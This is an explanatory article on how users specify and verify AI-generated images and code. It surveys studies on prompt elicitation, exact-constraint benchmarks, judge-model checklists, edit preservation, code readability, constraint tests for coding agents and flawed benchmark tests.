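Users can often recognise the picture they want even when they can't describe it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses this ability. The user types a short prompt, and a language model lists features that the prompt leaves open, such as the style or the colours. The system chooses one feature and shows a picture for each option, keeping everything else as similar as it can. The user clicks on a picture or types another answer. After a few rounds, the language model turns the answers into a detailed prompt.

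To choose the next feature, the language model generates plausible versions of what the user might want, and the system measures how much they differ. The score for asking about a feature is

α × H,

where α is how much the feature affects the match between picture and intention, and H is the entropy of the possible answers, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that for the lighthouse poster, fishing boats and sailing boats are equally likely, which gives H = 1 bit. A painted style has a probability of 0.9 and a photographic one 0.1, which gives H = 0.47. If style matters three times as much as the type of boat, the scores are 1.41 for style and 1 for the boats. The system asks about style first, although it is fairly sure of the answer.

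Wen and colleagues first tried the method with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks. The original prompts scored 0.554 for similarity to the intended picture, and prompts that a model had rewritten without asking questions scored 0.557. Asking questions chosen by a language model raised the score to 0.611, and asking questions chosen by the formula raised it to 0.621. Nearly all of the gain came from asking questions, and the difference between the two ways of choosing them is much smaller than the margin of error.

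In a second study, 128 people each had up to 15 minutes to make a picture of their own idea, half with this method and half by writing prompts. Those who answered visual questions rated the match between intention and result at 21.8 out of 28, against 18.2 for those who wrote prompts. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Both scores come from the participants' own ratings, and the questionnaire also asked how well the system had supported them.

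Asking the user to choose between pictures catches a mistaken outcome if the pictures differ in what they show. It catches a missed constraint only if the constraint is visible and one of them happens to remind the user of it, so it won't prompt a user to mention that the poster has to be A3. The method works best for desiderata such as style and palette, which people find hard to put into words.

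### What only the user can settle

All these methods ultimately have to compare the AI's reading with what the user wants. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Tests and second opinions from other models can reveal contradictions and gaps, but a clear, consistent request can still describe the wrong app.

The user may also not know yet what they want. One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues said the questions "helped me tease out details I had not thought of". Another participant's prompt grew from 21 words about a large bedroom to 160 words that included pop art and pastel murals. It is hard to tell how much of this the participant had wanted all along and how much the options suggested. Participants gave their own answer to fewer than 5% of the visual questions, perhaps because the options were good or because clicking was easier than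 typing.

Something similar happens in paid work. In the Upwork conversations that Li, Wang and colleagues analysed, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The data don't show why the rest came later, but some clients had probably seen a draft by then and realised what was wrong with it.

Sometimes the best way for the AI to check its understanding is to show the user a rough draft, even when it could ask in words. If the real action can't be undone, the user can look at a substitute first, such as a mock-up of a poster or a trial run of a program on a copy of the data.

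## Specifying and checking a generated image

Someone who wants the lighthouse poster can type the whole request as one sentence: a lighthouse at dusk, exactly three boats, no text, a muted palette. Most image generators also accept pictures, exclusions or masks, which work better for some parts of the request. The user then has to check the poster against the request, find out why anything is missing, and fix the problem without spoiling the rest.

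### Which channel suits which part

| Part of the request | Channel | For the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Text | "A lighthouse on a rocky coast at dusk" |
| Position | Layout image | A rough sketch with three hulls on the water |
| Style | Reference image | A photograph with the right greys and blues |
| Exclusions | Negative prompt | "text, letters, signature" |
| What an edit must leave unchanged | Mask | Only one patch of sea is open to change |

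Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. An encoder turns the text into lists of numbers that steer every step. Text is the natural way to specify the subject because it can name almost anything. But no step counts boats, and the word "three" only makes pictures with three boats more likely. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama call this soft conditioning and point out that it guarantees nothing (*LogicVal*, 2026).

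A sketch specifies positions more precisely than words do. In a common design, a second network processes the sketch and adds its signals to the generator's at each step. For style, an encoder can turn a reference photograph into numbers that the generator uses alongside those from the text. The photograph specifies the palette more precisely than a word like "muted", which covers a wide range of colours. But the generator may also copy parts of the photograph that the user didn't want, such as its boats.

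A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. At each step, a diffusion model often makes two predictions, one with the user's prompt (p) and one with an empty prompt (n), and exaggerates the difference:

n + s × (p − n),

where s is the strength of the guidance. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one, so the exaggeration pushes the picture away from whatever the negative prompt names. Suppose a single number measures how much lettering a step adds (real predictions contain thousands of numbers). The poster prompt gives 0.3, because posters usually have words on them. An empty prompt gives 0.1, and "text, letters" gives 0.8. With s = 3, the result is 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7 without the negative prompt and 0.8 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7 with it.

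Some fast models make only one prediction per step, so they can't use negative prompts this way. The user then has to put the exclusion in the main prompt, which can go wrong. One prompt in *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) asked for a nun reading alone with "no other people". Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo often failed on such prompts by leaving out the nun and drawing some other person or an unrelated scene. The researchers suspect that the word "people" overrode the rest of the prompt. For the poster, the user can write "plain sky and unmarked hulls", which avoids mentioning text.

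Some systems also expand a short prompt automatically before generating an image. In the same study, Ernie-Image-Turbo's score for rendering the right characters was 0.75 out of 1 without this expansion and 0.65 with it. Liang and colleagues say that expansion may add text nobody requested, which would ruin a poster that must have no text.

With a mask, the user marks the region of a picture that may change. In the usual method, the system restores the original picture everywhere else at each generation step, with noise added to match that step, so the generator can redraw only the marked region. Like constrained decoding for text, this makes most violations impossible. Some systems, though, treat the mask only as a hint and redraw the whole picture.

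Midjourney, a commercial generator that opened to the public in 2022, offered several of these channels early on. Users could exclude lettering by adding "--no text" to a prompt or supply a picture as a reference, and later versions added style references and edits to a chosen region. PromptPaint, a research prototype that John Chung and Eytan Adar presented in 2023, lets users mix prompts in different proportions, apply them to different areas of the canvas and switch between them partway through generation. Mixing suits desiderata, because someone who finds the palette too bright can add a little more "muted" and look again. It doesn't help with the number of boats, because a mixture of "two boats" and "four boats" isn't a request for three.

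### How well generators meet exact constraints

Most of the request will still go through the text, so it matters how reliably generators meet conditions stated in words. Abraham and colleagues tested this with scenes of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders, in eight colours and two materials, spread over four regions. Their test works as follows:

1. A program fills in one of 71 templates for logical constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it", and chooses the total number of objects.
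2. A solver, a program for logical problems, checks whether any scene could satisfy the constraint.
3. Another program words the request in a short and a long version.
4. The generator draws one picture for each prompt.
5. A person marks every object in the picture with its colour, shape, material and region, and the solver checks these marks against the constraint.

The person only has to describe the picture, because the solver does the logic. The researchers tested two commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT-Image-2, and two models with public weights, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. They trained the latter two further on scenes of this kind before testing them. The table gives the share of pictures that met every condition.

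| | One constraint | Three constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 57.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

If constraints failed independently, Gemini's success rate on one constraint (84% in the abstract) would imply 61% on three and 37% on six, but the actual rates are lower. Part of the gap may come from the choice of constraints, because each combined prompt draws on different classes of constraint and so probably includes more of the hard ones. The samples were also small, with only 25 satisfiable prompts each for three and six constraints.

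How often the models met a constraint depended heavily on its kind. Gemini met 91 to 98% of constraints on single objects, such as "no object is a sphere", and GPT-Image-2 met 72 to 75%. Both did much worse with rules like "only red objects can be to the right of any object", which Gemini met 53% of the time and GPT-Image-2 30%. Such a rule has to hold for every object in the scene, so one plausible arrangement isn't enough. Stating the rules at greater length raised GPT-Image-2's overall result for single constraints from 58% to 61% and hardly changed the other results.

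GPT-Image-2 failed mostly by drawing the wrong number of objects. Every prompt stated the total, and when the researchers ignored wrong totals, the model's success rate on prompts with one constraint rose from 58% to 83%. Gemini's rose only from 85% to 89%. GPT-Image-2 is therefore a risky choice for an image that needs an exact number of objects, though small totals such as three are easier.

The researchers also included prompts that no scene could satisfy, and told the models to return an empty scene if a description contradicted itself. Gemini returned an empty scene for 23% of the impossible prompts, and the other three models did for at most 2%. The paper reports 129 such prompts, but its breakdown adds up to 104, so the percentages may be slightly off. Ordinary requests don't include this instruction, so a user who asks for a gull on every mast and no birds will probably get a picture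 that breaks one of the two conditions.

These scenes are artificial, and a model might do better or worse with boats than with rubber cylinders. To save money, the researchers also ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting and Gemini at 1K resolution, and generated only one picture per prompt. A user who pays for the best setting and picks from several attempts might well get better results. Two of the researchers divided the 3,887 pictures between them, so nobody measured how often they would have agreed. The drop from one constraint to six is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact percentages may not.

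Liang and colleagues found similar weaknesses with 2,000 more ordinary prompts. Every model they tested was worst at counting and negation. Models can get even a simple colour wrong if it is unusual for the object. GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green tennis ball when asked for a white one.

### Checking with a list of questions

A user can check one poster by eye, but a shop that makes hundreds needs a faster method. The usual one is to turn the request into a list of questions and have a judge model answer them from the picture. *TIFA* (2023), an early version, has 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has about 13,500 yes-or-no questions for 1,080 more crowded scenes, and scores each picture by the share of elements rendered correctly.

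For the poster, the list might be:

- Is there a lighthouse?
- Is it dusk?
- Are there exactly three boats?
- Is the picture free of lettering, including on the hulls?
- How muted is the palette, from 1 to 5?

Some questions depend on others. If the picture has no boats, a question about their colour should count as failed, and Liang and colleagues instruct their judge model to mark it that way. Asking questions about the picture cannot show whether the system met the constraint on means, which was to use only the user's own photographs as references.

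Soft-TIFA, a later variant, replaces the plain yes or no with the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. It then combines the answers with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Suppose a list has ten questions, and nine answers score 0.95 while the one about lettering scores 0.05. The arithmetic mean is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86,

and the geometric mean is

(0.95^9 × 0.05)^(1/10) = 0.71.

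The geometric mean suits constraints better, because one clear failure lowers it more. The arithmetic mean suits desiderata, since the user may accept less of one quality for more of another. But even the geometric mean isn't strict enough for constraints. Ten middling answers of 0.71 would produce the same score as this poster, and in a list of a hundred questions, a single failure at 0.05 among answers of 0.95 would still leave a score of 0.92. It's safer to reject the picture if its lowest answer falls below some threshold.

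Soft-TIFA's probabilities are also an awkward measure of desiderata, because an answer of 0.6 to "Is the palette muted?" may reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than how muted the palette is. Asking the judge to rate the degree from 1 to 5 is more direct.

The judge's answers can be wrong too. Abraham and colleagues measured how often several automatic scores ranked a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would succeed half the time. Soft-TIFA and a judge that rates the whole picture succeeded in 80 to 92% of cases for the two open models, but only 54 to 68% for GPT-Image-2 and Gemini. The open models made obvious mistakes, such as missing or deformed objects, while the commercial models made subtle ones, such as reversing left and right. Both methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge, and newer models would presumably detect more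 mistakes.

The automatic check in *LogicVal* did better, at 88 to 98%. It uses one program to detect the objects and classify their colours and shapes, and the solver to test the constraint. Most of its errors were pictures that passed the automatic check but failed the human one. Recognising dusk is harder than detecting a red cube, so the check would need much better detection before it could be used on a poster.

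A precaution that takes less work is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from two judge models that answer the same questions. A shop could do this and have a person look at the pictures on which the judges disagree. Questions drawn from a prompt don't reveal what the generator added unprompted, so the paper also asks four fixed questions about every picture, covering plain backgrounds, sunset light, cold light and a vintage film look. For the poster, the user might ask about people, borders and signatures.

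### Omissions by the user and failures by the generator

If the poster has the wrong number of boats, the prompt may have left out the number or the generator may have got it wrong. *AtelierEval* (2026) separates these cases by checking each constraint in both the prompt and the picture.

| | Picture has three boats | Picture has two boats |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for exactly three | Success | Failure by the generator |
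| Prompt mentions only "boats" | A lucky guess that may not recur | Omission by the user |

The study used 360 tasks. The prompts came from 24 novices, 24 skilled users and eight language models. The people wrote theirs without seeing any results. Four generators then made four pictures from each prompt, and the evaluation kept the highest-scoring one. In a third of the tasks, the instructions listed explicit constraints. The table gives the share of these constraints that appeared in the prompt and in the pictures from two of the generators.

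| Source of the prompt | Stated in the prompt | Met by GPT-Image-1 | Met by Flux.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 48.2% | 62.8% | 50.1% |
| Skilled users | 78.1% | 81.5% | 72.4% |
| Three leading language models (average) | 33.8% | 47.1% | 37.5% |
| The task description itself | All | 69.6% | 32.2% |

Novices left about half of the constraints out of their prompts, even though the instructions listed them. GPT-Image-1 still met 62.8% of the constraints, so at least 14.6% were in the picture without being in the prompt. For skilled users with Flux.1 Pro, at least 5.7% of the constraints were in the prompt but not in the picture. Judge errors could explain part of that 5.7%, since the judge got 97.6% of the prompt checks and 93.4% of the picture checks right. Because they come from averages, the 14.6% and 5.7% figures are only lower limits, and the true shares are probably higher.

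When three leading language models wrote the prompts, GPT-Image-1's images met far fewer constraints than when it was given the unedited task description, while Flux.1 Pro's met slightly more. *AtelierEval* attributes the drop to a conflict between the language model's reasoning and GPT-Image-1's own rewriting of the prompt. A simpler explanation may be that the prompts left out most of the constraints, since checks found that they stated only about a third. Flux.1 Pro may have avoided a similar drop because its images met few constraints even when the full description listed them all.

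A user who asks a chatbot to write the prompt should therefore check that it still includes every constraint. This takes a minute and catches omissions before the image is generated, so they aren't mistaken for the generator's failure to follow the prompt. If the generator also rewrites the prompt, the user can check that version only if the system shows it.

### Pictures that pass every item and look wrong

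A picture can satisfy every question and still be bad. The poster might have its lighthouse and three boats, with no lettering and suitably grey colours, but one of the boats hovers above the water. Liang and colleagues describe this as a limitation of question lists, because splitting a prompt into small items neglects the whole. They don't report how often it happens.

They therefore add a second judge model, trained on expert reviews, which scores the whole picture, deducting points for what is wrong. To compare the two methods, they showed people pairs of pictures and asked which better matched the prompt. When the whole-picture judge named a winner, it agreed with the people 71% of the time, compared with 66% for the question list. The gain is modest, and both methods still often disagreed with the people.

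For visual quality, Liang and colleagues compare each picture with examples at six levels, from 0 to 5. If its structure is worse than that of the examples at some level, its final grade has to be lower than that level, however good the light and colour are. The grade is

the smaller of the structural ceiling and the overall quality.

This approach treats sound structure as a constraint and the other visual qualities as desiderata, so a beautiful sunset can't make up for a boat with two bows. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.97 out of 1 on the question lists, but only 16% of its pictures reached the top two levels.

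The generator that best follows constraints may also be a poor choice for beauty. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models separately for following the prompt, technical quality and beauty. FLUX.2-klein-9B came first for following the prompt and ninth for beauty, while Z-Image-Turbo came first for technical quality and last for beauty. These rankings came from automatic judges, whose ratings may not match the user's. Still, a user with strict constraints could reasonably choose a different model from someone who mainly wants a beautiful image.

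People often describe desiderata by comparison, which causes a further problem. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, found that image generators tend to draw the comparison as a real object. For example, when a writer likened a sunset to wine, the image had a wine glass in the foreground. The study is about figurative language in general, but a user who asks for a palette "like faded denim" similarly risks getting an image with a pair of jeans in it.

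Ma and colleagues gave 193 figurative prompts in four languages to five models. A judge model scored each picture from 0 to 3 on whether it kept the intended subject, avoided depicting the comparison literally, made sense as a scene and conveyed the meaning. Only 33.6% of pictures got full marks for avoiding a literal depiction, and 57.9% scored 0 or 1, while more than 70% got full marks on each of the other three criteria. DALL-E 2, from 2022, avoided literal depictions about as well as GPT-Image-2, so models seem to have improved little at this in four years.

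An ordinary question list can miss this mistake or even reward it. If the prompt mentions wine, "Is there wine?" seems a sensible question. Ma and colleagues had a judge model write and answer such a list for 200 of the pictures, and 84% got full marks. These scores barely correlated with scores that took the figurative meaning into account.

The researchers chose figurative prompts from books, websites and similar sources, so the failure rate for ordinary image requests is surely lower. The judge also had to choose the more conservative answer in doubtful cases. But when 12 people rated 30 of the pictures, their average scores closely matched the judge's.

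A general warning against adding unsupported content made no difference to this failure. Results improved when a language model identified which thing was the subject and which was only a comparison, and told the generator to express the comparison through colour, shape or light. This raised the average score for avoiding a literal depiction of the comparison by 1.08 points on the scale from 0 to 3. A user can do the same by hand by writing "soft greyish blues" instead of "like faded denim". A reference photograph would also work if it shows the colours without showing jeans.

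### Repairing one part of the picture

Suppose the poster is right except that it has only two boats. Generating a new poster might lose what the user likes about this one, so they ask for a third boat and no other changes. The outcome is now the added boat, and the main constraint is that the rest of the poster stays the same.

Editing models often break that constraint. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox and a woman's appearance, although the instructions concerned neither. Its method identifies the region the instruction concerns and preserves the rest, much as a mask would. This kept more of the original without making the model worse at following instructions. It worked badly when the model also shifted the viewpoint, because the preserved parts no longer lined up with the new ones and the result looked stitched together.

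A check on an edited image needs to cover both whether the requested change was made correctly and whether the rest was preserved, because a system that returns the image unchanged preserves it perfectly. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) uses judge models to assess preservation and correctness in separate runs, and doesn't penalise changes that the instruction requires. For example, a newly added boat needs a reflection in the water, which a simple pixel comparison would count as damage. *MTEdit* (2026) scores preservation from 0 to 10 and also penalises only unintended changes.

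*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) has a judge model write two lists instead of giving a score. One contains requested changes that are missing or incomplete, and the other contains visible changes that nobody requested. The lists are more useful than a score like "7 out of 10" to someone fixing a poster, because they can see what to fix from an entry like "the lighthouse has lost its railing".

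Small changes add up when a user makes one edit after another. *ACEdit* (2026) rated preservation from 1 to 5 after ten successive edits, and separately scored whether the system had carried out the edits. The paper's own method had the highest preservation score, 3.85, compared with 3.03 for the unmodified editing model and 1.29 for one competing method.

For the poster, the user can mask a patch of sea large enough for the boat and its reflection, and request all the changes to that patch at once. If more edits are needed, it helps to keep a copy of the first good version and compare each new version with it. A user who compared each version only with the previous one would miss a lighthouse that changes slightly with each edit.

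## Specifying and checking generated code

Most mistakes in a poster are visible at a glance, but a TODO app can look finished and still delete the wrong task, so checking the outcome requires running the program. An outcome test might add "buy milk" and "call Sam", delete "buy milk", and pass if only "call Sam" is left. This takes a minute by hand, and a program can repeat it after every change to the code.

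The other items in the request need checks of their own.

| Item | Check | What a pass doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Add and delete tasks | A program adds tasks, deletes some and reads the list | Errors on inputs it didn't try |
| HTML and JavaScript | Look at the files and open the page in a browser | JavaScript translated from another language |
| List survives closing the browser | Add a task, close the browser and reopen the page | Losing the list in a different browser |
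| Looks good on a phone | Open the page on one or two phones | A cramped layout on other phones |
| Copy no code from the web | Read the log of the AI's commands and web requests | Code the model remembers from training |

The table omits readability because no single test can establish it. An app could pass all these checks with functions named "x2" and no comments.

### Checking whether a beginner can read the code

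The quickest check is a proxy measure, a feature that a program can count and that usually goes with readable code, such as short functions or plenty of comments. Take a line that deletes a task:

`tasks = tasks.filter(t => t.id !== id);`

It keeps every task whose number differs from the given one. A limit on length would favour it over an eight-line loop that does the same thing. But a beginner who knows loops but has never seen "filter" or the arrow would probably find the loop easier.

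Combining several measures into one score doesn't solve this, because a good overall score can hide the one problem that stops a beginner. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that AI-written code was about as readable overall as human-written code but had different specific problems.

A judge model can read the whole program and answer a question about it, but its standard for good code may not match the user's. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judge models could predict real developers' choices between two AI suggestions. The best judge was right 68% of the time for code completions, 67% for chat answers and 56% for edits, compared with 50% for guessing.

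Those figures leave out pairs where the judge's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two suggestions. If those pairs count as errors, Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of completions, falls from 68% to 56%. For completions, the judges also gave too little weight to clarity and too much to whether the code seemed to work. In one edit, the developer preferred the version with more comments and less error handling, but the judge chose the other.

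This is indirect evidence about readability, because the developers weren't beginners and picked the code they liked best overall. Nobody should expect perfect agreement either, since when other people judged 30 pairs from each setting, the majority matched the developer's choice only 67 to 83% of the time. A judge might do better if asked directly about beginners, but its familiarity with "filter" could also make it overlook the difficulty. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that judges' decisions about code depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two versions should at least present them in both orders and ignore a verdict that changes.

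The most direct check is to give the code to beginners. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, did this with 32 students in their first programming course. Each student worked through five tasks:

1. The student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs.
2. The student read an AI-written function and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs.
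3. The student saw the right answers and described what had been difficult.

The students succeeded at only 32.5% of the tasks. Unfamiliar Python syntax was one of the main obstacles, and non-native speakers of English faced extra barriers. Another obstacle was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. Half of the functions were deliberately wrong. One was supposed to reverse the letters of each word and then sort the results, turning "cat" and "dog" into "god" and "tac", but it reversed the words again at the end and returned "dog" and "cat". A student who assumed that the function worked correctly would predict the wrong output without misreading any line.

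The 32.5% figure is out of date as a measure of AI-written code, because the functions came from Code Llama, which was a strong model in mid-2024, but the method is still useful. For the TODO app, the user could show a beginner the delete function and a list of three tasks, and ask what the list will contain after a given call. If the beginner will have to change the code later, it is better to ask for a small change, such as putting new tasks at the top.

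Asking people whether they understand the code is quicker, and it may be good enough. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers' ratings of their own understanding matched the measured results. But Zi and colleagues cite earlier research in which struggling students overestimated their ability. People can also be wrong about why they struggled. Some participants in the 2026 experiment, mostly novices, blamed features of the generated code, such as unknown functions and too much detail. They said another piece of code in the experiment had been easier to understand, but an AI had written that one too.

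A test with beginners can also mislead because two or three people may happen to know the one difficult command. Anyone who has read the first version of a program will find the second easier, so each version needs new readers. For a single app, it usually makes sense to reject bad drafts with a few simple rules and then try the code on one or two beginners. A user who is a beginner can be the test reader.

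### Separate tests for the outcome and a constraint

Many other constraints on code can be tested by running the code. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents break such constraints while fixing bugs. Its benchmark has 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python code repositories. Each task has an outcome test, which the paper calls a functional test, and a separate constraint test.

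In one task, a function that saves a table of data to a file silently accepts data types it can't handle, and the agent has to make it raise an error instead. The constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. An agent could raise an error without naming the type, which would pass the outcome test but fail the constraint test.

The constraints come from code review, in which a project's maintainers comment on a proposed change before accepting it. In one review for the data-validation library Pydantic, a contributor had added an option to leave certain extra fields out of the output. The feature worked, but it changed a public interface that other people's programs relied on. The reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead, and the contributor did so.

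He and colleagues didn't reuse the original bugs, partly because models may have seen the published repairs in training. They built each task as follows:

1. A language model extracts explicit requests from review comments on accepted changes. Filters remove requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and anything too vague to test.
2. An AI agent finds a place in another repository where a similar request would make sense, and inserts a bug there.
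3. The agent writes an outcome test that the original code passes and the broken code fails.
4. The agent writes a constraint test and two patches, a patch being a set of changes to the code. One patch passes only the outcome test, and the other passes both tests.
5. A program runs all the tests, a language model reviews the task for unnatural or badly worded constraints, and people inspect whatever is left.

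The two patches establish that the constraint is separable from the outcome and that no task is impossible.

The paper reports three rates. Let N be the number of tasks, F the number of repairs that pass the outcome test, and B the number that pass both tests.

- The functional success rate is F / N.
- The constraint following rate is B / F, so it covers only repairs that work.
- The joint success rate is B / N, which equals the other two rates multiplied together.

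GPT-5.5 fixed the bug in 227 of the 303 tasks, and 160 of those repairs also met the constraint. Its functional success rate was therefore 74.9%, its constraint following rate 70.5% and its joint success rate 52.8%. The four models together produced 644 working repairs, but 221 of them (34.3%) broke a constraint stated in the instructions, and outcome tests alone would not have caught any of these violations.

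The researchers also ran every task without stating the constraint.

| | Functional success, constraint omitted | Functional success, constraint stated | Joint success, constraint omitted | Joint success, constraint stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

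Stating the constraint raised joint success for every model, most of all for GPT-5.5 (11.5 points), but lowered functional success by 0.7 to 9.9 points. He et al. suggest that an extra requirement makes the repair more complicated and may steer an agent away from a simpler repair that works. In the SustainScore results, too, added constraints made models fail problems they had already solved.

Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences may be luck. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples of 303 tasks, chance would typically produce differences of about 4 points for the three stronger models. GPT-5.5's gain of 11.5 points and GPT-5.4-mini's loss of 9.9 are probably real, but changes of 3 points could easily be chance. The tests did not include any of the newest models, which may break fewer constraints.

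The constraint following rate is easy to misread because it is a share of working repairs, and the number of working repairs can change with the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 20.8% to 46.4% when the instructions stated the constraint. But the number of repairs that passed both tests rose only from 10 to 13, and most of the increase in the rate came from the drop in working repairs from 48 to 28. Joint success, the share of all tasks with a repair that passes both tests, is safer for comparing two prompts because the number of tasks stays the same.

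About half of the working repairs met the constraint even when it was omitted (360 of 706, based on the reported percentages). Presumably the agents could infer the project's conventions from the surrounding code. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested followed unstated rules much less often, but those rules mostly concerned permissions, which an agent can't learn by reading code.

Among working repairs by the three stronger models, 74 to 82% met constraints about telling a missing value from an empty one, but only 46 to 63% met constraints that required the repair to cover more than the reported case. For example, a user of a TODO app might report that apostrophes break the list and ask for a repair that works for all punctuation. An agent that fixed only apostrophes would solve the reported problem without meeting that constraint.

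The filters in the first step exclude readability from the benchmark. Its tasks are also partly artificial, since an AI agent wrote the bugs and tests. The 34.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break constraints in everyday work, but it is good evidence that working code often breaks a constraint even when the agent knows about it.

### What maintainers would reject

A constraint test checks one stated rule, whereas a maintainer can reject a change for any reason. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass the tests. The study uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with outcome tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed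 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so that an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the AI's acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below its test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. METR estimates that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

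Some of these rejections were about the outcome rather than constraints. Maintainers' main reasons were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the bug properly. A patch that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug has failed on the outcome, and the tests were too weak to detect it. So the 24-point gap comes partly from incomplete outcome tests and partly from conditions that the tests were never meant to check. METR had warned in an earlier post, *Research Update* (2025), that qualities such as good documentation are hard to score automatically.

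METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to the maintainer's comments and try again. Better prompts might also have helped. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. On the other hand, good patches often include tests, and METR made it easier for the AI to pass by asking the maintainers to ignore missing ones.

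The 68% figure is for human patches that the projects had already accepted, yet a current maintainer wanted changes to almost a third of them. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual tools. But the result also suggests that what counts as good enough depends partly on the reviewer. If one person writes the request and another reviews the code, it is worth asking the reviewer for their conditions before the AI starts.

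### Tests with unstated assumptions

Outcome tests can also reject code that does what the user asked for. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, found several examples while studying whether explicit security requirements make AI-written code safer. One benchmark he used was BaxBench, which has a model write the server side of an application, runs outcome tests on the program, and then tries real attacks on it.

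For each of 28 programs, an AI agent used Farinha's own security manual to select requirements, without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote the program, once with these requirements and once without.

| | Passed the outcome tests | Passed and resisted every attack | Share of working programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| With security requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |

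Working programs were safer with the requirements, but there were fewer of them. Six programs failed the outcome tests with the requirements although their counterparts had passed without them. Two of the six had ordinary mistakes, such as using a piece of software that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed:

- One program required passwords of at least 8 characters, but the test used "pass1".
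- One refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.
- One rejected a login request containing a field that the specification didn't list.
- One rejected a request that didn't declare what type of content it contained.

BaxBench's task description didn't specify a minimum password length. A program could accept or reject "pass1" and still be consistent with the description, and published US guidelines call for at least 8 characters. But the test passes only if the program accepts a five-character password. The test was supposed to measure whether the program does what the request says, but to pass, the program must also accept the test's own values. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether logging in works.

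Such an assumption also biases comparisons. Safer programs are most likely to reject "pass1", so the test lowers their functional scores without affecting those of careless programs. The assumption can also disrupt the security check. The test user could not log in to the program that rejected the extra field, so one of the attacks ended without a result.

Farinha reran some of the code from a separate experiment, in which a coding agent wrote programs in two Python frameworks. The rerun used stronger passwords and keys and valid card numbers, but the tests were otherwise unchanged. In one framework, the number of programs that worked and resisted every attack rose from 16 to 20 among those written with the requirements and stayed at 17 among those written without them. In the other, it rose from 17 to 19 with the requirements and stayed at 19 without them.

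These numbers are small, and Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results. He was also testing his own tool, generated each program only once and decided alone why programs failed. The number of programs that both worked and resisted attack didn't rise significantly in any of his experiments, so the study is weak evidence that his requirements help overall. The examples of bad tests don't depend on these statistics, since readers can check for themselves that "pass1" has five characters.

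Tests taken from real projects can have the same fault. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, tests that accompany a proposed change are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to validate that particular change. A program that solves the problem differently could fail them.

But a failed test can also mean that the code is wrong. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a program stores values in the header of a web response. Attackers can insert extra header lines unless the program checks for line breaks. One model, given background on such weaknesses, added this check but also restricted the language field to a single language. The program was safe from the attack but didn't meet the request, because the task description lists "en-US, en; q=0.9", which names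 two languages, as a valid value.

A user can tell these cases apart by checking whether the request makes the test's values valid. If it does, as with the two languages, the program is wrong. If the request doesn't settle the matter, as with "pass1", the test has added a condition, and the user has to decide whether they want it. A user who wants to allow short passwords should add that to the request. Otherwise, they should choose a test value that any reasonable program would accept.

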